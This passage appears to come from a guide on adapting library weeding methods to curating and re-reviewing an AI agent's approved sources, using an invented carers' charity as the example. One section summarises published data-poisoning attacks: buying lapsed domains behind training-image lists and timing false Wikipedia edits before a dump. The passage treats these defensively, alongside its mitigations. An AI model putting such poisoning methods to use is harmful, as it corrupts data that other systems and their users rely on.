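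Most of the six faults carry over to an agent's sources with small changes.

| Letter | In a library | In an agent's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | The book is factually wrong | A fact on the page fails a check against an outside record |
| Ugly | The book is too worn to mend | Software extracts the text badly, for example by scrambling a table of rates |
| Superseded | A new edition or a much better book exists | A later version has replaced the page |
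| Trivial | The book served a passing fad | The page served a passing event, such as a consultation that has closed |
| Irrelevant | The community no longer needs it | The page is outside the policy's scope, or the users it served have gone |
| Elsewhere | Readers can easily get it from another library or online | Another approved source gives the same answer |

Larson marks "ugly" as not relevant to e-books, which don't wear out. The criterion is relevant to an agent, though, because a badly extracted table can put the right number next to the wrong benefit.

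### Three pages, three outcomes

Suppose it is December 2029 and the Midshire agent has been running for three years. The charity has written its own formulas, in which the first number is the years since the publisher last revised the text and the second is the years since the software last retrieved the page for an answer. Benefit rates get 1/X/MUSTIE, local services 1/2/MUSTIE and general advice on caring 5/2/MUSTIE. Three invented pages come up for a decision.

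| | Table of benefit rates | Page about a carers' choir | What to do if a carer collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1/X/MUSTIE | 1/2/MUSTIE | 5/2/MUSTIE |
| Last revised | April 2028 | January 2027 | March 2024 |
| Last retrieved | Yesterday | May 2027 | Never |
| Faults | Superseded | Misleading: the choir has closed | None found |
| **Outcome** | **Move to the archive** | **Delete** | **Keep** |

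The table of rates is the most urgent case because people are still using it. The X in the middle of the formula means that popularity is no reason to leave the table in place. The charity moves it to the archive, where it is still available for questions about 2028. A telephone call confirms that the choir has closed, and nobody needs its old rehearsal times.

The page about a carer collapsing exceeds both numbers. A nurse checks it and finds the advice still correct, and no other approved page covers the subject. The charity keeps it and records an exemption from the second number, so the page won't return to the list of candidates just because nobody has needed it, though the nurse's check will still expire.

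### What records of use can show

The second number in a CREW formula is based on the assumption that a book nobody has used for years is unlikely to be used in the future. The best-known evidence comes from *Use of Library Materials* (1979), in which Allen Kent and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh followed books that the university's main research library had acquired in 1969. By the end of 1975, readers had borrowed only about 60% of them. The researchers calculated that a book still unborrowed after six years had about one chance in fifty of ever being borrowed.

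In The Scholarly Kitchen (2016), the librarian Rick Anderson gathered figures from studies done before and after the Pittsburgh one, at 18 libraries and library groups. On average, close to 40% of the books had not been borrowed, almost exactly the Pittsburgh figure. But individual results ranged from 14% to 70%, and some studies had followed books for only a few months. One reader replied that the match was probably a coincidence, since the studies had defined books and periods so differently.

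Critics at Pittsburgh and elsewhere objected that borrowing is only one kind of use. Kent's team had looked at books left on library tables, found that readers had also borrowed about three-quarters of them, and concluded that borrowing records were an adequate guide to all use. Selth, Koller and Briscoe (1992), in *The Use of Books within the Library*, argued that the team had sampled the wrong books, because it chose books that people were already using, while a librarian deciding what to discard needs to know whether people have used the unborrowed ones.

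Selth and his colleagues could answer that question because staff at their library, at the University of California, Riverside, had spent seven years stamping a date in every book they found on a table or ledge. In a sample of 13,029 volumes, 11.2% of the books other than serials had a recorded use inside the library but no recorded loan. At that rate, a library of a million volumes that weeded by borrowing alone would discard about 112,000 that someone had recently used. The true number is probably higher, because readers put most books back themselves. In an earlier British study that Selth's team cites, readers had consulted 1,184 books but left only 62 of them on desks.

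An agent's builder can make the same mistake by counting citations. The log of retrieved passages is a better measure of use, because it includes pages that the agent consulted without citing. But it still omits pages that the search should have returned and didn't. Larson suggests that a good book nobody borrows may be on the wrong shelf or have the wrong subject headings. A builder can check for the equivalent problem in a minute by asking the question that a page answers, in a user's words, and seeing whether the search finds the page.

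Stanley Slote, who studied weeding for much of his career, concluded that the time since a book's last loan was the best single indicator of whether anyone would borrow it again. *Weeding, Part 2* (Greiner, 2012) reports that he also found that loans rose in several libraries after staff removed long-unused books. Greiner, a librarian, prefers weeding by last loan date to CREW because it reflects what a library's own readers want. He would list every book that the library has owned for at least five years and nobody has borrowed in the past five. A librarian would then look at each book and could keep it by checking it out and straight back in, which resets the date of its last loan.

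How well past borrowing predicts later borrowing depends on whether the prediction is for a whole shelf or a single title. *Citations and Circulation Counts* (White, 2017) examined 864 zoology books and 403 politics books at Massey University in New Zealand. The correlation between a book's number of loans and the months since its last loan was −0.52 for zoology and −0.42 for politics, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 or −1 is a perfect one. Books with more loans tended to have been borrowed more recently, but a cut-off based on loans would have discarded many books that readers later borrowed.

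White also counted how often scholars had cited each book. The correlation between citations and loans was only about 0.3 in both subjects, so a book can be important to researchers even if few people at one university borrow it. The correlation between past and later citations was much higher, at 0.88 and 0.91. White recommends using both measures. McAllister and Scherlen (2017), in *Weeding with Wisdom*, argue for different rules in fields such as history, where scholars depend on old books that few people borrow.

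Records of use also reflect what a library has offered. A mathematician who commented on Anderson's article recalled a university librarian who ordered books based on what people already borrowed. The selection suited the department of fifteen or twenty years earlier, when it was full of algebraists. The geometers who replaced them had few geometry books to borrow, so the records showed little demand for geometry. Similarly, if an agent has never answered questions about young carers, young carers may have stopped asking, and its logs would then show little demand for sources on the subject.

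### Does weeding make a collection better?

In a separate post, *Weeding, Part 1*, Greiner (2012) wrote that CREW "sounds right" but that he knew of no study showing it produces a better collection. He also doubted two of the faults, saying that readers seemed to mind ugly books less than librarians did and that a library would be foolish to discard a bestseller merely because people could get it elsewhere.

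At least one controlled experiment had tested weeding in general. Roy's *An Investigation of the Use of Weeding and Displays* (1987) studied eight small public libraries in Illinois. Two put 11% of their adult lending books into storage, two set up displays, two did both and two changed nothing. Turnover, which is loans divided by books held, rose by an average of 9% in the libraries that only weeded and 23% in those that did both, but the differences among the four groups were not statistically significant.

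Despite the 9% rise in turnover, weeding alone probably didn't increase lending in those two libraries, unless they were also buying many new books. Removing 11% of the books raises turnover by about 12% if loans stay the same, because they are divided among fewer books. Weeding together with displays did significantly increase loans. With only two libraries in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from weeding alone.

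The Midshire charity is in a better position than Roy was because it can rerun its test questions on a private copy of the corpus without the pages it is considering removing. If the answers improve or stay the same, the removals are probably safe for questions of that kind. The test questions need to include rare and serious ones, or the comparison will favour removing the pages that matter in an emergency.

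### Why low use is a weak reason

Discarding an unread book frees shelf space in a library, but deleting a page that an agent's search never retrieves saves almost no storage and frees no room in the model's input. The main benefit of deleting the page is that nobody has to spend time checking that it is still right.

That time can be well spent on a page that hardly anyone needs. Suppose there is a one-in-fifty chance each year that somebody asks what to do when a carer collapses, and the charity values a correct answer at 500 points on the scale it used for choosing sources. The page is then worth an average of 10 points a year, as much as ten ordinary answers. The Pittsburgh odds measure how likely a book is to be borrowed, not what the borrower would lose without it.

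The page has to be correct when someone needs it. A rarely used page that nobody checks can be worse than no page, because its errors may go unnoticed until someone relies on it. If the charity doesn't have the resources to check such a page, it should remove it and have the agent give an emergency number instead.

Heavy use doesn't show that a source is sound, either. Larson warns that readers may keep borrowing outdated books about dinosaurs because the subject is popular. An error does more harm on a page the agent uses often than on one it never uses, so the charity should check its most-used pages first. ALA's *Collection Maintenance and Weeding* advises keeping some little-used titles, especially if no other library in a lending group owns a copy. A similar rule would protect any page that contains the only approved answer to a question.

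### Keeping weeding separate from censorship

ALA also tells libraries not to use weeding to remove controversial material. It recommends objective criteria, such as publication date, borrowing history and physical condition. It also recommends a policy that names any parts of the collection exempt from weeding.

CREW doesn't fit that advice perfectly. Its examples of poor content include books with biased, racist or sexist views, and it recommends weeding child-rearing books with outdated ideas about gender roles. Many librarians would defend these judgements, but they concern viewpoints. This mattered in *Little v. Llano County*, a case about 17 books that officials had ordered out of a Texas county's public library. The readers who sued presented weeding as neutral maintenance, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in May 2025. Jensen (2025), in *A Gold Standard Tool for Library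 Weeding Was Quietly Shut Down*, quotes the opinion, in which the court cites the manual at length and calls such advice "unmistakably viewpoint discrimination". The court didn't forbid weeding. It reasoned that if removing books for their viewpoint were unconstitutional, ordinary weeding would be too.

By then the manual had disappeared from the state library's website. Jensen found that people could still download it in December 2024, but by late February 2025 a notice had replaced it. In the notice, the Texas State Library and Archives Commission says that its library development division has archived the manual and has no plans to update it, but gives no reason. Jensen suspects political pressure but acknowledges that this is conjecture. Librarians still use the method, and South Dakota's guide of September 2026 recommends its basic approach.

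The Midshire charity can reduce the problem by using "misleading" only for factual claims that someone can check. If a campaign group's page argues that the government should double Carer's Allowance, the charity may disagree but has no grounds for calling the page misleading. If the page says the government has doubled it, the charity can check the claim against the official rate. Anyone who objects to the argument itself can use the appeals procedure.

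Objective criteria can still serve as a pretext. A manager who dislikes the campaign group could remove its three-year-old page under the age rule but keep equally old pages from the council. The charity should therefore apply each formula to every page in a category at once and publish a list of the pages it removed.

### Two large removals

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) has removed journals for not replying. It lists scholarly journals that anyone can read free of charge, and some funders pay publication fees only for journals on the list. In March 2014 DOAJ introduced stricter criteria and required the journals already listed to reapply. On 9 May 2016 it removed those that hadn't.

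Frantsvåg (2019), in *The DOAJ Spring Cleaning 2016 and What Was Removed*, compared the directory's files from just before and just after the cleaning. DOAJ had removed 2,859 of 11,644 journals, or 24.6%. Single-journal publishers lost nearly a third of their titles, while publishers with more than 50 journals lost almost none. The removed journals did worse on some technical measures. For example, only 19% had a standard Creative Commons licence, compared with 42% of the older entries awaiting a decision on their new applications. But nobody had examined the removed journals' research, so the process did not show that it was worse.

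DOAJ staff had emailed the contact for every such journal at least four times, according to its announcement, which infoDOCKET reproduced. But some journals had not updated their details since 2003, and DOAJ thought that many small publishers had probably never received the emails. By the end of the project in December 2017, DOAJ had also rejected 2,058 applications after assessing them. It had therefore removed more journals for not applying than for failing the assessment. Frantsvåg notes that another publication nevertheless described the removed journals as "dubious".

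A similar exercise in Midshire would most affect the small groups whose local knowledge the agent most needs. A carers' choir with one volunteer is more likely to miss an email than the county council is. The charity should telephone before removing a source that hasn't replied, and should record "no reply" as the reason so that nobody later assumes the source was inaccurate.

Wikipedia's editors remove sources more gradually, discussing them one at a time. They keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) reports that the list covered 356 web domains in September 2021. Editors had "deprecated" 36 of them, meaning they had agreed that articles should generally not cite them, and had blacklisted 18 for persistent abuse such as spam.

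Baigutanova and colleagues compared English Wikipedia before 2018, when the list didn't yet exist, with its state in March 2022. The share of articles citing deprecated or blacklisted sources fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, while the share citing sites on outside lists of unreliable sources hardly changed. This suggests that the editors' decisions contributed to the fall, and that it wasn't just part of a general improvement. But editors may have deprecated sources they were already removing, so the comparison doesn't prove that the decisions had an effect.

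The clean-up was incomplete. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that the list had grown to 880 domains by late 2025, but that editors did not enforce it strictly. Blacklisted sources made up only 0.04% of citations, yet about one article in 167 still cited at least one. Blacklisting a source also does not remove text that people have already written from it. An agent's builder faces the same problem with stored passages, saved answers and summaries.

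### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a published paper, it publishes a notice and usually leaves the paper online, marked as retracted. The publisher should also send the notice to Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for journal articles. Databases and reference software can then use the DOI to match the notice to the paper. They can also use Retraction Watch's database, which includes some retractions that publishers never reported properly.

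A notice can fail to arrive at any of these steps. A publisher may mark its own page but send nothing to Crossref, and a copy downloaded earlier will have no mark. Every paper in a curated corpus is such a copy. The notice is also a separate document, often a paragraph long, so a search may return the paper without it, as happened with the software flaw whose fix ranked 420th.

The builder can store each paper's DOI and have software check them against retraction records every night. The software should suspend any matching paper until someone reads the notice to see why it was retracted. A journal may retract a paper for invented data or for publishing the same results twice, and duplicate publication doesn't make the results false. The absence of a match shows only that nobody has recorded a retraction.

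The Midshire corpus might contain no research papers but still depend on one. A charity's leaflet on dementia could recommend an exercise programme because of a trial that a journal later retracted. The leaflet itself would carry no retraction notice. If the software also stores the DOIs in the leaflet's references, it can alert a selector to the retraction, and the selector then has to find out whether other evidence supports the advice.

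Deleting the paper and the leaflet may not be enough, because the model may have learned the finding in training. The charity can test this by asking the agent about the exercise programme after the deletion. If the agent still recommends it, the charity can add a short approved note that names the programme and explains that the journal has withdrawn the trial.

### Taking a source out

Larson separates deciding to remove an e-book from actually removing it, because a library may decide to discard a title that only its supplier can delete. When a source is removed from an agent, copies can survive in even more places. The charity could follow these steps.

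1. Suspend the source. One person takes it off the allowlist and hides its passages from the search, without deleting anything. Users stop seeing it within minutes, and staff can easily reverse a mistake.
2. Review it. Larson advises that people who take no part in selecting books should not make the final decision to discard them, although volunteers can collect candidates. The same division suits an agent: software finds pages that exceed the formula, and a selector decides. The selector should also tell the publisher, who may be able to correct the fault the same day.
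3. Restore the source, delete it or mark it as historical. A historical page moves to the archive with its validity dates.
4. Clear the copies. A system that searches both by keyword and by meaning may have two indexes, and each needs clearing. Staff should also clear stored web pages and saved answers, and check the separate lists that control page fetching and the firewall. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, it may have written down "the choir meets on Tuesdays" without recording where it read that, so staff have to search the notes for the claim as well as for the publisher's name.
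5. Stop the source from coming back. Larson tells librarians to mark discarded books clearly, because kind people who find them at garage sales will otherwise return them to the library. A program that copies approved sites every night will do the same with a deleted page unless its instructions change too.
6. Test the result. Staff ask the questions that the source used to answer, in several wordings, and read both the answers and the log of retrieved passages. If the old claim appears and the log shows no passage containing it, the claim probably comes from the agent's notes, a saved answer or the model's training. If the log shows another page with the same claim, that page needs a review of its own.
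7. Record the reason, the evidence, the date and the person who decided. The entry should stay in the publisher's record after the text has gone, so that a new selector who comes across the choir's page doesn't approve it again.

For the table of benefit rates, the test in step six needs two questions. The agent should give the current rate when a carer asks what the benefit pays now, and the old rate when a carer asks what it paid in 2028.

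## How approval decays, and what re-review costs

A source that was good when staff approved it can go bad later, and they can remove it only once someone notices. Its pages can disappear, its text can change, its domain can pass to a new owner, or its publisher's standards can slip while the address and owner stay the same. A check that finds one of these changes can easily miss the others.

### Pages that disappear

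For *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took about a million web pages that an archive had collected between 2013 and 2023, and tried to open them in October 2023. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone, as were 22% of those from 2021 and 8% of those from earlier in 2023. Overall, 25% of the pages were gone, 16% from sites that still worked and 9% because the whole domain had stopped working. A checker that tests only homepages would therefore miss most losses. The pages were a random sample of the web, so a list of carefully chosen publishers should lose fewer.

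Chapekis and colleagues relied on the status code that a server sends with each page, such as 404 for "not found" or 200 for success. But a server can send the success code with the wrong page. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, checked 4,795 pages that AI systems had cited in answers to experts' questions in 2023. By status code alone, 11.8% were dead. The figure rose to 16.0% when Zhang also counted error messages, substitute pages and parked domains sent with a success code. In a separate sample, about 13% of sites returned a success code for an address Zhang had made up.

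Link checkers also raise false alarms, because many sites block requests from software. About a quarter of the cited pages did so, though a person could probably open many of them in a browser. But if the carers' centre starts blocking automated visitors, the Midshire charity's software can no longer copy the centre's timetable, even if people can still open the page.

### Text that changes

Changes to text are much more common than missing pages. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) summarises earlier research, in which more than 75% of the web references in scholarly papers led to pages that had changed since the authors cited them. The figure for doctoral theses was about half. These studies counted many changes that would make no difference to a reader.

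Zhang asked more narrowly whether a page that supported a particular claim in 2023 still supported it in October 2026. Of the pages the software could read, 5.8% no longer did. The gap between the studies' results suggests that most changes to a page leave its support for any one claim intact, though the studies covered different kinds of pages over different periods, and Zhang used an AI model to judge support.

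Zhang's figure would have been 21.9% if the software had treated every page with a success code as genuine. In 79% of the apparent changes, the software had received something other than the article, such as a CAPTCHA or an empty page frame. Without checking for such pages, a charity could drop good publishers because of a fault in its own software.

### Domains that change hands

The *Ashland Daily Tidings*, a newspaper in southern Oregon, opened in 1876 and closed in 2023. According to OPB (2024), Oregon's public broadcaster, the paper's website then came back with eight supposed contributors, none of them reporters working in the area, and stories that appeared to be AI-written. *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) reported that new articles were still appearing almost every day. An allowlist that had included the paper's web address since 2022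 would have admitted all of these articles.

Owners can let a domain lapse for sensible reasons. *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*, in Twin Cities Business, reports that the owners of the *Southwest Journal*, a closed Minnesota newspaper, stopped paying for its domain partly because the county library had already archived every story. The archive preserved the articles but did not protect anyone who still trusted the address.

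In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. They studied ten image collections used to train AI models. The publishers distribute lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after anyone looked at them. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections. One of them, COYO-700M, already contained expired domains on the day of its release because gathering the addresses had taken nearly a year.

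Their second attack targeted Wikipedia and didn't require a domain. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of its English articles twice a month, and its software copies them in a predictable order. An attacker could insert a false claim into an article just before the software copied it. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but the published copy would keep the false version permanently.

Carlini and colleagues searched two of the image collections and found no signs that anyone had used the lapsed-domain attack. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections added a check that compares each downloaded file with a code computed from the original. Three large collections released later lacked such codes. The work concerned training data, but an agent's allowlist has the same weakness because it also approves addresses whose content can change.

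### When the intake changes

The quality of a publisher's new material can also fall while its domain and old pages stay the same. Suppose that in 2024 a selector approved all of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. If AI tools make papers quicker to write, researchers may submit many more, and some of the new ones may have less to report.

Growth would leave the agent searching a different mix of papers from the one the selector approved, though growth alone wouldn't show that the average paper was worse. The links would still work and the owner would be the same. The papers from 2024 would be as good as before, so the selector could keep them and admit newer papers one at a time, or only after a journal has accepted them.

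Neglect can have a similar effect. Axios' *Web rot rising* (2026) reports that many publishers have neglected their older websites. A site without an editor may look the same as it did on the day of approval, but information that changes, such as benefit rates, may be out of date.

### Stored copies and live pages

Which of these changes reach an agent depends on whether it searches stored copies or reads live pages.

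| After approval | Agent with a stored copy | Agent with the live page |
|---|---|---|
| The page disappears | Keeps the text | Loses the text |
| An attacker or new owner alters it | Keeps the approved text | Reads the altered text |
| The publisher corrects a mistake or updates a rate | Keeps the old text | Reads the new text |
| An attacker altered it just before the copy | Keeps the false text until someone replaces it | Reads the true text once the publisher restores it |

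The charity's plan to copy pages every night and hold back sensitive changes combines the two. A builder who includes Wikipedia can wait before accepting new edits or, as Carlini and colleagues also suggest, copy the pages in a random order so that attackers can't time their edits. Waiting helps much less on a site with one part-time editor, who may not notice a false telephone number for months.

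Holding back every change would be too strict. Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million of the roughly 400 million images in the LAION-400M collection had changed within a year of its release. They looked at a few thousand of the affected domains and saw nothing malicious.

The charity should also keep the copy that the selector approved, even after loading newer ones, so that a reviewer can compare it with the current page. Public archives are only a partial substitute. According to Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), 26% of the 5.4 million addresses in a wider sample from Chapekis and colleagues were dead, and the archive had copies of about three-fifths of those. Another 18% of the sample still worked but had no archived copy, so their text would be lost if the pages disappeared.

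### Alerts and what they miss

Librarians who ran subject gateways had to maintain thousands of links, and they automated what they could. Pitschmann recommended running a link checker at intervals of between one week and three months, and found that longer intervals were counterproductive. DESIRE advised checking at least weekly. At SOSIG, the social science gateway, the software tested more than 7,000 addresses every Sunday, and one person then spent about a day a week on the errors. Staff dealt with missing pages first and watched server faults for a few weeks, because many cleared up on their own. The software could delete links that kept failing, but staff left that feature off and judged each case themselves.

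Dead links are only one kind of failure, so the charity needs several alerts.

| Alert | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Link checker | Missing pages and dead domains | A wrong page that arrives with a success code |
| Checksum, a code that changes whenever the text does | Any edit, however small | Whether the edit matters; a page that should have changed but didn't |
| Comparison of meaning | A page that is now about something else | One altered digit in a telephone number |
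| Domain record | An approaching expiry date or a new registration | A sale of the whole company, or a break-in |
| Validity date | Rates and timetables that have run out | A rule that changes without warning |
| Watch on the publisher's staff and policy pages | A closure, a merger or new rules for contributors | Lower standards that nobody announces |
| Complaints from users | Errors that someone recognises | Errors that users believe |

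*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), which measures how often AI search tools cite particular sites, computes checksums from each page's readable text to avoid alarms when a publisher changes only the code behind the page. But it treats a changed checksum only as a sign of a potential update. *SemLink* (2026) proposes a checker that compares meanings to find links that still work but lead to irrelevant content. It would suit the reborn newspaper better than a benefits page, where a change from £196 to £204 leaves the sentence almost identical.

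An alert about domains has to come early to be useful. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a web analytics service that closed in 2014. Attackers later registered its expired domain and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops whose pages still loaded the service's code. Midshire's software could warn staff a month before any approved domain expires, and suspend a source as soon as its domain has a new registration date.

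### How often to review

Alerts miss some failures, so the charity has to decide how often a person should check its sources. In this invented example, its list has grown to 300 sources, and 2% of them, or six, go bad each year. The failures are spread evenly over the year, and each review takes 20 minutes.

With an annual review, a source that goes bad stays on the list for half a year on average. At six such failures a year, about three bad sources are on the list at any time (6 × 0.5). A quarterly review cuts the average stay to an eighth of a year and the number of bad sources to about 0.75 (6 × 0.125).

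Suppose alerts catch 80% of failures after a week. Those 4.8 failures a year add only 0.09 to the average number of bad sources. The remaining 1.2 go undetected until the annual review and add 0.6.

| Plan | Bad sources on the list at any time | Hours of planned review a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual review | 3 | 100 |
| Quarterly review | 0.75 | 400 |
| Annual review with alerts | 0.7 | 100, plus time spent on alerts |

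Alerts do slightly more good here than 300 extra hours of review a year. They also take less staff time, unless following them up takes more than 300 hours, which would allow about 17 twenty-minute checks a week. SOSIG's day a week on dead links works out at roughly three minutes per address per year, or 15 hours for 300 addresses. The charity should expect to spend longer because it would be watching for more than dead links, but it could spend many times those 15 hours before reaching 300.

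The most doubtful figure is the 80% of failures that alerts are assumed to catch. Alerts are good at detecting missing pages and lapsed domains, but bad at detecting a publisher's slow decline. If they caught only 40% of failures, annual review would leave about 1.8 bad sources on the list, and the charity might want to review more often.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer recognises every bad source. If each review missed half of them, bad sources would stay on the list three times as long on average. Annual review without alerts would then leave nine bad sources on the list, and quarterly review would leave 2.25. Hurried quarterly reviews may therefore achieve less than the table suggests.

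Sources also differ in how likely they are to fail. For a fixed number of hours, the best review frequency rises with the square root of the failure rate, so a source that is four times as likely to fail should get twice as many reviews. If 60 small sites fail at 5% a year and the other 240 sources at 1.25%, the charity could spend its 100 hours reviewing the small sites about every seven months and the rest about every fourteen. That would reduce the number of bad sources from 3 to 2.7, which hardly justifies a complicated timetable.

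Differences in harm can matter more. The same rule applies if the charity multiplies each source's failure rate by the damage a failure would do. If an error on a page about emergencies would do 100 times as much damage as one on a page about a choir, the emergency page should get ten times as many reviews.

### What happened to Intute

Intute, a free British catalogue of hand-picked websites for universities, shows what can happen when human review has to cover a large part of the web. It was formed in 2006 by merging SOSIG and other subject gateways that began in the 1990s. *Intute Reflections at the End of an Era*, by Joyce, Kerr and colleagues, describes its history from the inside. Seven universities ran it, with more than 70 partners. In 2008 it averaged over 11 million page views and more than a million searches a month. By 2009, 67% of British universities had built its content into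 their own library pages or other systems.

The cost of the work was a concern from early on. *Comparative Evaluation of the Subject Based Gateways Approach* (Haynes, Streatfield and colleagues, 1998) reports estimates from gateways of £3.20 to £34.00 per catalogue record. One gateway estimated that each record took 20 to 45 minutes, depending on the cataloguer's experience. Pitschmann calculated a cost of about $74 per site from one American project's budget, assuming the project reached its goal of 10,000 sites.

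Each new record also added maintenance work, which Haynes and colleagues expected to matter more as the catalogues grew and aged. Reviewing SOSIG's 7,000 resources once a year, at 20 minutes each, would have taken over 2,300 hours annually, more than a full-time job. In practice, its staff concentrated on broken links.

Intute absorbed funding reductions of 15% a year without cutting its service. Then its main funder, JISC, which paid for digital services in British universities, cut its funding by 80%. Consultants had already found little interest in subscriptions to the whole service, and attempts to sell advertising failed during the economic crisis. Staff considered asking volunteers to choose the sites. In a survey, 54% of respondents said they would contribute, but most of them were from the library world, and market research suggested that someone would still have to check the contributions.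 In July 2010 the service began to wind down on a final year of maintenance funding.

Search engines had also changed what users needed. Dempsey, in *Curating the web*, contrasts the gateways' editorial choices with Google's ranking, which drew on links that millions of people had made without Google having to pay them. Joyce and colleagues objected that search rankings do not guarantee quality, and the later history of pages written to be retrieved supports their objection. But although quality control was needed, nobody was willing to pay for it at that scale.

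The Midshire charity has a much smaller job. It can spare 100 hours a year to re-review its 300 sources, partly because it doesn't try to cover every subject. It should still budget for those hours before approving the sources, since a grant that pays only for building the list would leave the sources without re-review a year later.

### Whether AI reviewers change the cost

The experts Haynes and colleagues consulted in 1998 correctly predicted that AI would not replace human judgement of websites within seven years. Pitschmann expected that people would eventually write the criteria and machines would apply them. When Intute's staff tested automatic cataloguing, early results suggested that it did not necessarily save money. AI models are now far more capable, so the old cost figures are a poor guide to what a review has to cost today.

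If a model compared each page with its approved copy, looked up every figure and drafted the form, a person might need 5 minutes per source instead of 20. Quarterly review of 300 sources would then take 100 hours a year, the same as annual review without the model. Even if the shorter reviews missed half the bad sources, they would leave an average of 2.25 on the list, compared with 3 under a perfect annual review.

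There is little evidence on how well models do this work, and the clearest test covers only the simplest part of it. Zhang tested how well software recognises downloads that lack the page's real content. The model Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, caught 57% of these failures. Three simple rules caught 86%, with about the same false-alarm rate. The rules flagged a page if it had fewer than 930 characters, if a request for an inner page ended at the homepage, or if the text resembled the site's response to a made-up address. The charity should use such rules first because they cost almost nothing to run.

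In the same study, a different model, Claude, did much better with more information. It supplied the reference labels after seeing text from both the simple download and a full browser. A person then checked 60 of the pages without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with it on 47 of the 57 that the person could decide. After discussing the ten disagreements with Claude, the person accepted its label in every case. In six of them, the person had judged the browser's version or the live site instead of the downloaded text. This is not an independent test, because Claude took part in the discussion, but it suggests that human reviewers shouldn't automatically be the standard for tedious work.

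Deciding whether a publisher still deserves trust is harder. The study of credibility ratings by Loru and colleagues found that older models relied on features of language, which a new owner can copy. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), on AI agents that pick up manipulated scientific datasets, proposes instructing the agent to look for credible papers that use a dataset, check its stars and downloads, compare it with similar datasets and consider whether someone has manipulated it. Stars and downloads are easy to inflate. Comparing the dataset with others is more promising because it uses evidence from outside the source, as the Midshire selector does when checking a charity register.

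False alarms can also use up the time saved. If a model reviewed all 300 sources every week and wrongly flagged 5% of them each time, it would raise 780 false alarms a year. At 20 minutes each, the charity would spend 260 hours checking them to find six bad sources. It could avoid most of this work by running the model only when something has changed, or once a quarter, and by recording dismissed alarms so that an unchanged page doesn't raise the same alarm again.

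None of these studies measured how often a model overlooks an approved source that has since become unreliable. The charity can estimate this by making private copies of 50 approved sources, altering ten of the copies, and counting how many of those ten the model misses. It might replace the named editor on one, put last year's rates under today's date on another, and fill a third site with fluent articles by invented staff. If the model finds the outdated rates but accepts the invented staff, a person should keep checking who runs each site.
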